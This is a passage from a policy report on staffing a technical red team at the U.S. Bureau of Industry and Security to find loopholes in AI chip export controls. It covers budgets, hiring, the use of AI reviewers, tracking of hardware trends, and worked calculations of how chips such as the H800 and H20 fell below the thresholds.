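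As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled BIS's budget for fiscal 2027. BIS asked for $450 million, up from $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. The House Appropriations Committee also backed an increase, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*.

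Meanwhile a stopgap law was funding the government, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so BIS could not count on money for the 38 engineers.

A bill on hiring could matter more for a red team than the budget request. H.R. 7003, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts from outside the civil service and pay them as much as senior federal specialists. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates an average cost of $390,000 a year per expert, including benefits and operating expenses.

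The Senate's version, the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026), would limit each expert to five years. It would let the under secretary decide which skills BIS needs, so BIS could use some of the 25 places for a red team. In June, Representative Shreve proposed adding the hiring authority to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The pay would still be well below what leading chip and AI companies offer senior engineers, so recruiters would have to rely partly on the appeal of the work.

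### An example team

The table below shows an illustrative team, not an official plan. The pay grades come partly from two BIS job notices on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site. BIS offers GS-14 to engineers who analyze AI systems, chips and cloud services. It offers GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, to engineers who develop regulatory policy and resolve technical disputes. The table assumes that Congress passes the expert-hiring bill and that the team can use it.

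| Role | Main work | Grade | Team of six | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Ranks findings and argues them with drafters | GS-15 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip designer | Works out what a company could build within a limit | Outside expert | 1 | 2 |
| AI model engineer | Judges how well a chip trains or runs current models | Outside expert | 1 | 2 |
| Data center engineer | Examines clusters, links and remote access | GS-14 | 1 | 1 |
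| Export control lawyer | Looks for openings in the text and drafts fixes | GS-14 | 1 | 1 |
| Market analyst | Estimates sales and the harm from over-control | GS-14 | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturing specialist | Estimates what foreign factories can supply | GS-14 | 0 | 1 |
| Intelligence liaison | Brings in classified evidence | On loan | 0 | 1 |

At CBO's figure of $390,000 a person, the team would cost between $2.3 million and $3.9 million a year. BIS's request for 38 engineers works out to about $308,000 each, which would lower the team's yearly cost to between $1.8 million and $3.1 million. Even the highest figure is less than 1 percent of what the Senate committee would give BIS. Buying or renting many chips for tests could add to the team's cost.

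The smaller team could review a typical rule, but it would have only one person in each specialty. If its chip designer left, nobody could check a claim about what Nvidia might build. In the larger team, two chip designers could work separately on the same draft and compare their findings. If the outside experts serve five-year terms, the team should hire them in different years so they don't all leave together.

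### AI systems as reviewers

Bray gives no trial or other direct evidence that AI systems find gaps in export rules, but they are well suited to some of the work. An AI system could search the regulations for outdated numbers, such as the forgotten 500 MTOPS figure in the computer rules. It could generate thousands of imaginary chips that comply with a draft rule and estimate how fast each would run a given AI model. It could also argue, as a company's lawyer might, that a particular product falls outside a definition.

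AI reviewers would produce far more possible gaps than drafters could read about. The engineers would have to discard chip designs that nobody could manufacture or sell at a profit, and decide which of the others defeat the rule's purpose. Without that step, using AI reviewers could slow the process.

The team should also test its AI reviewers before relying on them. Asking a current model to find the gap in the 2022 rule would prove little, because its training data probably include many articles about the A800. A fairer test would use invented rules with planted gaps, and include some sound rules to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

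Using commercial models also creates a conflict of interest, because AI developers have views on chip controls. Triolo notes that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have supported the controls. Other developers may want to sell to the countries the controls cover. The team would find it hard to tell whether a developer's position had affected its model's advice, so it should give the same draft to models from at least two companies and have an engineer examine the differences. The team should run the models on computers that the government controls, because seeing a draft rule early could be worth billions of dollars to a chip buyer.

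### Industry influence, conflicts, clearances and leaks

Companies that supply the team with technical facts will also try to influence its conclusions. *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS commentary (Powers 2026), reports that Commerce is engaging less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement. Meanwhile, Bloomberg's sources said that when companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him to get a license approved. Private calls favor companies with good access, and nobody else can check what the companies claim. The team should keep a written record of every contact with a company and put important technical questions to at least one of its competitors.

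Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid among the staff, because the best candidates will often own shares in chip or cloud companies and may plan to return to the industry. The U.S. Senate bill leaves existing ethics laws in place, and both job notices require employees to report their finances confidentially. Officials should go further and require new members to sell their shares in companies that the chip rules affect, and to agree not to work on those rules for a company for a year after leaving. These conditions would put off some good applicants, which is another reason to offer higher pay. People from advocacy groups may instead have a published position to defend, so the leader should not assign them to review a rule they campaigned for.

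Both notices also require US citizenship and a clearance for top secret intelligence. Applicants for the GS-14 job must be able to obtain the clearance, while the USAJOBS notice for GS-15 requires it before the person can start. Security investigations can take many months, and a good engineer may accept another job in the meantime. The team should let new members begin with public chip specifications and published rules, so that only those who handle intelligence need the highest clearance from the start. The missile defense program described earlier managed with young engineers who had no classified information.

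Leaks are most dangerous when the team finds a gap in a rule already in force. Buyers often know about the gap because they are already using it, but they don't know that the government has decided to close it, or when. The team should therefore keep its technical findings separate from any plan for a new limit, and far fewer people should see the plan. The plan must still reach everyone who has to act on it, unlike the warning about airport shoe screening, which only 13 people could read. A record of who opened each document would discourage leaks and help investigators trace any that occur.

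## Watching for technical changes that could weaken a rule

The 2022 chip rule assumed that chips with slow links were poorly suited to training large models, but DeepSeek's engineers got around the H800's slow links by reorganizing the work. The growth of inference also weakened the 2023 rule, which relied on processing speed. A team can catch such failures sooner if it lists the assumptions behind each rule and checks them on fixed dates.

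### Keeping a list of assumptions

The team starts by asking what must be true of the technology for each number and definition in the rule to serve the rule's purpose. A limit on total processing performance (TPP), for example, works if chips below it are much worse at the restricted work than chips above it.

Each assumption needs an observable sign that would show it is failing. The sign should be something a person can test, such as "a chip below the limit generates text faster than an H100", rather than a claim engineers could argue about indefinitely, such as "inference is becoming more important". One team member follows each sign in agreed sources and reports on it by a set date, even if nothing has changed.

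The team then ranks the entries by effect, likelihood and how soon they could reach a product. Effect means how much more of the restricted work a compliant product could do, and multiplying it by likelihood gives a rough order. For example, a 30 percent chance of a compliant chip that triples the work a buyer can do ranks above a near-certain 20 percent increase in that work.

Time to product matters because the government responds slowly. It took 12½ months to close the A800 gap and 14 months to restrict the H20. A change that could reach the market within about a year therefore deserves a warning now, even if it has only a 50% chance of happening. Estimates of time to product also go out of date. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next AI chip by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

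### How fast the hardware changes

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the specifications of 102 data center GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Data center GPUs are the type of processor most AI developers use. The table gives growth trends for all 102 and for the best model of each year.

| | All models, growth per year | Doubling time | Best models, growth per year | Doubling time |
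|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit processing speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% | 1.32 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 30% | 2.68 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 30% | 2.66 years |
| Speed per unit of bandwidth | 33% | 2.46 years | 30% | 2.62 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | 23% | 3.39 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years | 9% | 8.45 years |

These rates help set review dates. If a harmless line of chips runs at half the speed limit today and improves at the average rate, it will reach the limit in about 17 months. A speed limit therefore needs to be reviewed at least once a year. Bandwidth takes more than two years to grow as much as speed grows in one, so a bandwidth limit can go longer between reviews.

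The trend is a poor guide to any single launch, though. Two design changes in 2016 and 2017 together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. The estimated trend also depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI studied a wider range of processors than Del Sozzo and colleagues, separated types of arithmetic that they had combined, and found 16-bit speed growing by only 36 percent a year. At that rate, the 17 months would become 27. The team should use the trend to set its calendar and also recheck the list whenever a company announces an important chip.

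### Changes in how models use chips

Developers now use inference to build models as well as to run them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the best ones more likely. Models also write synthetic data that developers use to train later models. As IFP points out, the government designed its controls when inference played a small part in developing leading models. This shift further weakens any limit based on processing speed alone.

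Memory matters even more in long conversations, because the store of intermediate results grows with every token. In an example from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, if Meta's Llama 2 7B could handle a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the stored results would take up 68.7 gigabytes, five times as much as the model's weights. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the longest conversations models accept have been growing about 30-fold a year.

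Model designers are also reducing this load. Meta's later Llama 3 8B needs a quarter as much storage for the same conversation, and a method that DeepSeek introduced cuts storage to roughly a tenth of what the standard design needs. These reductions can weaken rules that limit memory bandwidth, such as the January 2026 rule on chips like the H200, because a bandwidth limit restricts a model less when the model has less data to read.

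Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to fetch. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the score stays the same even though the chip does twice as many operations. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 can perform 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,000 trillion 4-bit ones. If models work nearly as well with 4-bit numbers, the same limit allows four times as much useful work.

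Engineers can already compress a model's weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate results are harder to compress because a few can be about a hundred times larger than the rest. Precision also affects how officials should read product claims. Nvidia has advertised a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing, but it compared 16-bit speed in 2016 with 4-bit speed in 2024 and counted a shortcut that skips zeros. The gain in TPP, which doesn't count the shortcut, is about 130-fold.

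More efficient training methods let a developer build the same model with less computing power. They weaken every threshold meant to hold back a capability, including the 12 million TPP cap in the remote-access rule, because the capability available below the threshold keeps rising. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown hardware-centered controls, partly for this reason, but gives no measured rate of efficiency improvement. The team could measure that rate by tracking how much computing power developers need to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of tests.

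### Changes in how companies build chips and systems

The machines that print chips can only cover a limited area at once, and Nvidia's designs had nearly reached that limit. Since 2024, Nvidia has built its leading chips from more than one die, joined by a fast connection inside the package. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. Multi-die designs affect the rule's definition of a chip, because a company could sell dies that each fall below a TPP limit for someone else to join later. A limit on performance density is harder to avoid this way, because joining two identical dies doubles both TPP and area, so the density doesn't change.

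Rack-scale systems apply the same idea to whole cabinets of equipment. Their links are fast enough for many chips to share memory and work on one model almost as a single computer. These systems weaken limits on individual chips, just as clusters undermined the old limits on computers. They also give Chinese companies more computing without American chips, which raises the lowest chip limit worth having.

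Huawei has made this approach central to its strategy. Its latest system can join up to 8,192 chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026), although the version planned for an October conference had 1,024. In AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the company says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but not how many chips each one contained. It also says its largest clusters could support a million processors. The team should give such maximums little weight until a customer trains a large model on such a system.

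Specialized inference chips trade some flexibility for faster or cheaper text generation. Some, such as those from the American companies Groq and Cerebras, keep much of the model's data in memory on the processor itself, which is faster than fetching it from separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A control on HBM would not cover these chips, and neither would a bandwidth limit that counts only memory outside the processor. GPUs still bring in about 80 percent of revenue from AI processors.

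### Advanced chips from older machines

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and China can't buy them. Older immersion machines use 193-nanometer light and focus it through a thin layer of water. A factory can print finer patterns with these older machines by exposing the same layer two, three or four times, although this takes longer and causes more defects. Repeated exposure weakens equipment controls that depend on the type of chip a buyer says it will make, because a machine sold for older chips can also make newer ones.

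In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, each able to make up to 2.4 million wafer passes a year. They conclude that these machines could support several million wafers of 7-nanometer chips. For the more advanced 5-nanometer process that SMIC is developing, they cite costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. They also forecast that China's machines would "almost certainly" be able to print Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies in 2026.

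The forecast doesn't depend on the wafer estimate, which is probably too high because 2.4 million passes would require a machine to run every hour of the year. A wafer holds about 90 dies of 600 square millimeters, a plausible size for a large AI chip. If only one in five worked, Huawei would need about 90,000 wafers. CSIS had already estimated SMIC's output of advanced wafers at about 20,000 a month, so Huawei's target would take four to five months of that production.

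Later news suggests that component shortages, especially of advanced memory, were a bigger obstacle than printing. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that in September the company still couldn't meet demand and had raised the price of one AI chip by 60 percent, blaming tight component supply. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies could not get enough advanced memory to make more AI chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was getting yields of 20 to 30 percent on its most advanced HBM, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. There is no public count of Huawei's 2026 output, so the forecast may have been accurate for dies but a poor guide to the number of finished AI chips.

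China's lithography continues to improve. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Chinese factories have used older machines to make nearly 5-nanometer chips, but that experts doubt going further would be economical. China is also building its own immersion machines. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five. If those work reliably, foreign export controls on new machines will matter less.

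### The list in December 2026

The table is based on the assumption that the rules are meant to limit China's ability to train and run advanced AI models at scale. The most urgent entries come first. The ratings and the numbers in the warning signs are judgments that a real team would have to revise.

| Change | Assumption at risk | Current evidence | Warning sign | Source and next review | Effect, likelihood, time to product |
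|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack-scale systems | Joining many weak chips is impractical | Over 1,000 Huawei systems shipped, per AsiaOne | A lab trains a leading model on 10,000 Huawei chips | Technical papers, at each major Chinese model release | High, happening, on sale |
| More inference | Training is the work that matters most | Developers use inference within training | Inference takes over half of a leading lab's computing | Interviews with labs, quarterly | High, happening, on sale |
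| More efficient training | A given model needs a fixed amount of computing | DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s with slow links | Computing needed for a fixed test score falls by half | The team's own measurements, quarterly | High, very likely, no new product needed |
| Older lithography | China cannot make advanced chips in quantity | Nearly 5-nanometer chips, but memory is short | CXMT's HBM yield passes 50 percent | Intelligence and suppliers, January 2027 | High, likely, one to two years |
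| Memory bandwidth as the limit | Processing speed shows a chip's value | Speed has grown much faster than bandwidth | A chip below the limits beats an H100 at generating text | Tests, at each chip launch | High, but recent rules partly cover it, on sale |
| Lower precision | TPP reflects useful work at any bit length | Nvidia chips have supported 4-bit arithmetic since 2024 | A leading lab trains mainly with 4-bit numbers | Papers and research code, twice a year | Medium, likely, on sale |
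| Specialized inference chips | Fast inference needs HBM | GPUs have about 80 percent of revenue | A chip without HBM matches an H100's cost per token | Performance tests, twice a year | Medium, possible, on sale |
| Several dies in a package | Officials can tell what counts as one chip | Nvidia's leading chips use several dies | A company offers single dies designed for later joining | Packaging companies, yearly | Medium, possible, under a year |

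The lithography entry is due for review in January because CXMT planned to begin limited production of high-bandwidth memory by the end of December 2026. The entry groups lithography with memory because a finished AI chip needs both.

### Which signs are public

Engineers often describe a design in public before anyone can buy it. Huawei plans to present an HBM design at a San Francisco conference in February 2027. Its data connections are twice as dense as those in the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that it is unclear how close the design is to production. A conference paper can show that engineers know how to design something, but a factory may still be unable to make it.

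Technical standards can give similar notice, because companies have to agree on a format before their products can share it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, published a standard for 4-bit numbers in 2023, and Nvidia's chips supported it the following year. Research code shows which number formats and chips developers use. Procurement notices can reveal the size and timing of a planned data center, though a buyer who wants to hide a project is unlikely to publish one. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, which is longer than it took to close the A800 gap, so patents are more useful for tracking manufacturing methods that take years to develop.

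Nvidia's product documents give less detail than they used to, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some specifications of its newest chips. BIS could ask Nvidia for the missing figures, which is one reason to give the team access to companies.

Chipmakers usually keep yields, factory output and unreleased designs secret, and AI labs usually don't disclose how they divide their computing between training and inference. The public learned of CXMT's yields only because unnamed people told Reuters. Huawei is already shipping its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). The team would need intelligence to find out who makes it and how much they can supply. Prices can partly make up for missing production figures, as when Huawei's price increase gave a visible sign of shortage.

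### From a research paper to a warning memo

The H20 shows how a list like this might have worked. The relevant assumption was that a chip with a slow processor would be of limited use to a leading AI lab.

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solved more math problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Readers could see at the time that better answers might require more inference, but they couldn't know that labs would build their leading models around the idea. The finding deserved a place on the list, rated low likelihood and due for review in a year.

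By November 9, 2023, the team could have known from SemiAnalysis's article on the H20 that a chip below the new limits would outperform an H100 at inference. The physical reason was already well understood. It was still unclear how much inference mattered to labs, but a product was only a few months away.

In February 2024, the H20 went on sale and Nvidia's chief executive gave his 40 percent estimate for inference. He was selling the chips, so the figure needed checking with cloud companies. Still, the assumption now looked doubtful enough for a memo, which might have read as follows:

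> March 1, 2024. The October 2023 limits are based on the assumption that a slow processor makes a chip much less useful, which is no longer true for generating text. Nvidia's H20 is below the limits, is now on sale in China, and appears to generate text about 20 percent faster than an H100. The team is highly confident about the chip and moderately confident that inference is important to building better models. Its confidence should rise if a leading lab releases a model that improves markedly with more computing per answer. The team asks to test an H20 within two weeks and asks BIS to find out how many China has ordered.

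More evidence came in August 2024, when *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Charlie Snell and colleagues, reported that extra computing per answer could let a small model beat one 14 times larger on some problems. On September 12, OpenAI announced o1 with a chart showing that its accuracy rose as it used more computing per answer. This was the sign named in the memo, and the team should have raised its confidence that day. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, anyone with suitable hardware could run a reasoning model and count the tokens it generated.

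These dates fit IFP's claim that AI engineers saw the change coming. But the memo is easy to write in hindsight. In March 2024, the H20 would have been one entry among many, and a careful team might have waited for o1 before writing it.

The early memo would also have saved less time than its date suggests. If officials had taken ten months to act, as they did with the A800, a March 2024 warning would have led to a license requirement for the H20 in January 2025, only about three months before the actual one.

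## Testing a chip threshold against designs that comply with it

A warning memo about a chip like the H20 can rest largely on arithmetic. The October 2023 limits involved only two quantities, and a team could have worked out what kind of chip would escape them before Nvidia announced one. The test has six steps:

1. State the rule's purpose as a workload, meaning a specific computing job with a target speed or cost.
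2. Write the rule as inequalities, using its exact text.
3. Search for designs that satisfy the inequalities and that a company could make and sell.
4. Estimate how well those designs would do the workload.
5. Count the harmless products that the rule covers.
6. Change the measure or the number, and repeat.

### Turning the purpose into a workload

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the BIS notice that introduced the first chip rule, cited China's use of AI to monitor its citizens as well as military concerns. The bureau wanted to limit China's progress in both AI and supercomputing.

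Nuclear weapons simulation and AI need different chips, because simulating a nuclear explosion usually takes 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best data center GPU of 2025 does 64-bit arithmetic about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's, although the two are nearly equal at 16 bits. A red team therefore needs separate test workloads for simulating weapons, training AI models and running them.

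For running models, the goal might be that each long answer from a model with 70 billion weights costs at least three times as much on a compliant chip as on an H100. Officials would have to choose the factor of three, because it is a policy judgment. The team could then calculate whether the rule meets that goal.

### Calculating speed and density

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full definition of total processing performance:

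TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do each second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. TPP includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and addition are counted as separate operations, as they are on data sheets. The unit of TPP is therefore trillions of operations per second times bits, although the rules give it as a plain number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

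An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit operations, and scores 15,832 either way. Its 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second would score only 4,288. BIS uses the higher score, 15,832.

Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, but an asterisk marks that figure as including the zero-skipping shortcut, which TPP leaves out. Anyone who repeated this calculation and missed the asterisk would double the chip's score. The H200 has the same processing speed, so the same mistake would give it a score of 31,664 and wrongly put it well above the January 2026 limit of 21,000.

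Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimeters. BIS counts the area of every logic die made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. evokernel-specs' *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, an online specifications page, lists the H200's die area as 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 19.4. The formula is undefined for a chip made entirely with older, flat transistors, because its applicable die area is zero.

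### The limits of 2022, 2023 and 2026

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions over all inputs and outputs but leaving out its working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800.

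The link condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" such a rate, so a limit that software could undo should not have exempted a chip. But BIS also assumed that the rate was the highest one in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so a manufacturer could understate it there.

The 2022 text was also ambiguous about bit length, which it set by the longest input or output of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so an exporter could not be sure whether to use 16 or 32, and the choice could double the score. The current definition uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

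In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau replaced this test with two paragraphs, 3A090.a for the most capable chips and 3A090.b for a band below them. Together they cover a data center chip in these cases:

| TPP | Performance density at which the controls apply |
|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
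| 4,800 or more | Any |

Paragraph .a includes every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and every chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The other covered chips fall under .b.

The January 2026 rule left these limits in place and changed how BIS treats applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of an export from the United States to China or Macau if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the memory used in both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary graphics cards. A chip that reaches either limit still faces a presumption of denial.

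A team should take these tests from the official text, because summaries often change them. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists the 2023 limits as additions to the 2022 test, although BIS had removed that test. Del Sozzo and colleagues present the same limits as part of a rule from January 2025.

The official text can also contain mistakes. BIS published its 2025 definitions in a correction, issued after 26 days, because a license table from January had applied a requirement to the whole entry "except 3A090.a" instead of to 3A090.a. The corrected text lets a chip manufacturer show that a processor is harmless by attesting that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the allowance is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but the text gives no figure for 2028. Anyone who tried to write these provisions as inequalities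 would notice both the error in the table and the missing year. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule has since narrowed manufacturers' options for proving that a chip is harmless.

### Six Nvidia chips under each test

The table applies the three sets of limits to Nvidia's published specifications. The B300 was Nvidia's most powerful data center GPU of 2025. Its TPP is calculated from the H200's, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found it exceeds by a factor of 3.54. Link bandwidth is the combined bandwidth of the fast connection between GPUs and the ordinary connection to the server. The B300's density is a minimum because it assumes two dies of the largest size that printing machines can make.

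| | A100 | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 | About 56,000 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 | Over 30 |
| Link bandwidth, GB/s | 664 | 1,028 | 528 | 1,028 | 1,028 | Over 1,800 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| October 2022 test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
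| October 2023 tests | Covered by .a | Covered by .a | Covered by .a | Not covered | Covered by .a | Covered by .a |
| January 2026 limits | Under both | Under both | Under both | Under both | Under both | Over both |

BIS seems to have based the 2022 limits on the A100. The chip's score was only 4 percent above the 4,800 threshold, and its connection to other GPUs ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

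The H800 had more than three times the processing speed that the 2022 rule set as its limit, but the rule covered only chips that reached both that limit and a second one on data transfer rate. Nvidia cut the connection between GPUs from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, which brought the chip's total transfer rate down to 528, below the second limit, and left its processing speed unchanged. When a rule joins two limits with "and", a designer can avoid it by getting below either one. If the 2022 rule had used "or", Nvidia would have had to slow the processor as well.

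BIS responded to the H800 by dropping the link condition, so link bandwidth no longer counted after October 2023. The H20 has the H100's full link bandwidth, which is more than double the H800's when only the connection between GPUs is measured. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, so the density limit that applies is 3.2, and its density of 2.9 is under that limit. The rule didn't cover memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 19 percent more of it than the H100.

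The density limit did make the H20 wasteful to produce. Nvidia used a full-size die with much of its processing capacity disabled, and the disabled parts still count toward the area. A chip with the H20's TPP needs more than 740 square millimeters of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2, compared with about 122 at the H100's density. The limit therefore made Nvidia use roughly six times as much silicon for the same processing speed, but the H20's buyers were paying largely for memory.

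*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the 2023 limits more favorably. It argues that technical thresholds are imperfect but workable, and that the 2023 update "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips" because smuggling replaced lawful workarounds. That conclusion is fair for chips used to train models but wrong for chips used to run them, since Nvidia lawfully sold more than a million H20s.

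Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate how much performance each set of limits withheld from China. The B300's TPP is 3.54 times that of the H800, the best chip Nvidia could have exported under the 2022 test, and 23.6 times that of the H20. Once the United States allowed H200 exports, the ratio returned to 3.54, because the H200 has the same processing speed as the H800.

### The conditions on an H200 license

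The H200's TPP and memory bandwidth are each about a quarter below the January 2026 limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another example, is closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's published speed. Officials apparently started from products already on sale, as with some of the computer limits of the 1990s and 2000s.

A chip below both limits qualifies for case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies several things:

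- The exports will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same chip.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
- The recipient has described its physical security and how it checks its customers, and has listed intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
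- A recipient that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- An independent US laboratory will test a sample from every shipment.

The laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the deal beyond its testing fee. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a different chip under a familiar name. There is still no limit on link bandwidth, although it affects how well the chips work together on training.

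The IAPS think tank memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the 50 percent cap would initially allow up to 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips, about two years of Chinese production. It doubts that BIS could check exporters' claims about factory capacity, or detect prohibited remote users once the chips were in China. The technical limits are much easier to enforce, because a laboratory can test a chip against them before export.

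The official summary also requires that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the paragraphs that amend the regulations don't include this condition. Without it, a company could design a new chip just under the limits and sell it in both countries. BIS can still refuse an application to export such a chip, and IAPS infers from a related tariff that the government intended to approve only the H200 and the MI325X. But a red team should report the difference, because a later official may rely on the regulation rather than the summary.

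### Searching below a limit

The easiest place to search is near a rule's limits. A company that wants to sell the most capable lawful chip will usually push each restricted property close to its limit and improve whatever the rule doesn't restrict. Under the 2023 limits, such a chip would have a TPP just under 2,400, a density just under 3.2, the fastest available memory and full-speed links, which essentially describes the H20.

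Nvidia announced two other chips for China at the same time, each just under a different threshold. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, against a threshold of 3.2. The L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, and density doesn't matter below 1,600. SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line". Chiao's reference page also noted that the limits left room for chips with modest computing power and high transfer rates, such as the then-rumored H20.

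A computer can search far more designs than a person can. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) worked out which parts of a chip's design the US rules restrict. They then estimated how fast a wide range of designs that complied with the limits on TPP, link bandwidth and performance density would run a large language model. The best designs would read prompts 4 percent faster and write answers 27 percent faster than the restricted chip they used for comparison. The larger gain in writing is expected, because writing depends more on memory, which the rules restrict much less than processing speed.

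Ning and Wentzlaff also found that chips with the same theoretical speed can run the same model at very different rates, so a limit on speed alone will allow some powerful chips and block some weak ones. Combining speed with features of the chip's architecture narrowed the range of performance by a factor of up to 42.4. These results come from simulated designs running models, not training them. A red team can score a proposed measure in a similar way, by taking every design that the measure treats as equal and checking how much their performance on the workload varies.

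A team wouldn't need to write its own simulator. *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) is a published tool that estimates how well a proposed chip would run language models.

### Estimating performance

Before running a simulator, the team can get a rough answer from two formulas:

reading speed = operations per second ÷ (2 × number of weights)

writing speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

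Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights, which take up 70 gigabytes. The table compares an H100 and an H20 on two jobs.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, tokens per second | 14,100 | 2,100 |
| Writing, tokens per second | 48 | 57 |
| Summary: read 20,000 tokens, write 200 | 5.6 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| Reasoning: read 1,000 tokens, write 10,000 | 209 seconds | 175 seconds |

The H20 takes more than twice as long as the H100 to summarize a document but finishes the reasoning job 16 percent sooner. To meet the target of tripling the cost of a long answer, an H20 would have to cost more than three and a half times as much as an H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues use prices that imply the H20 cost less than a third as much as an H200. The 2023 rule therefore fell far short of the target for this workload.

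These are theoretical maximums that don't account for stored intermediate results. When many users share a chip, the H100's faster processor also regains some of its advantage. But the H20's advantage based on the bandwidth figures is close to SemiAnalysis's more detailed estimate.

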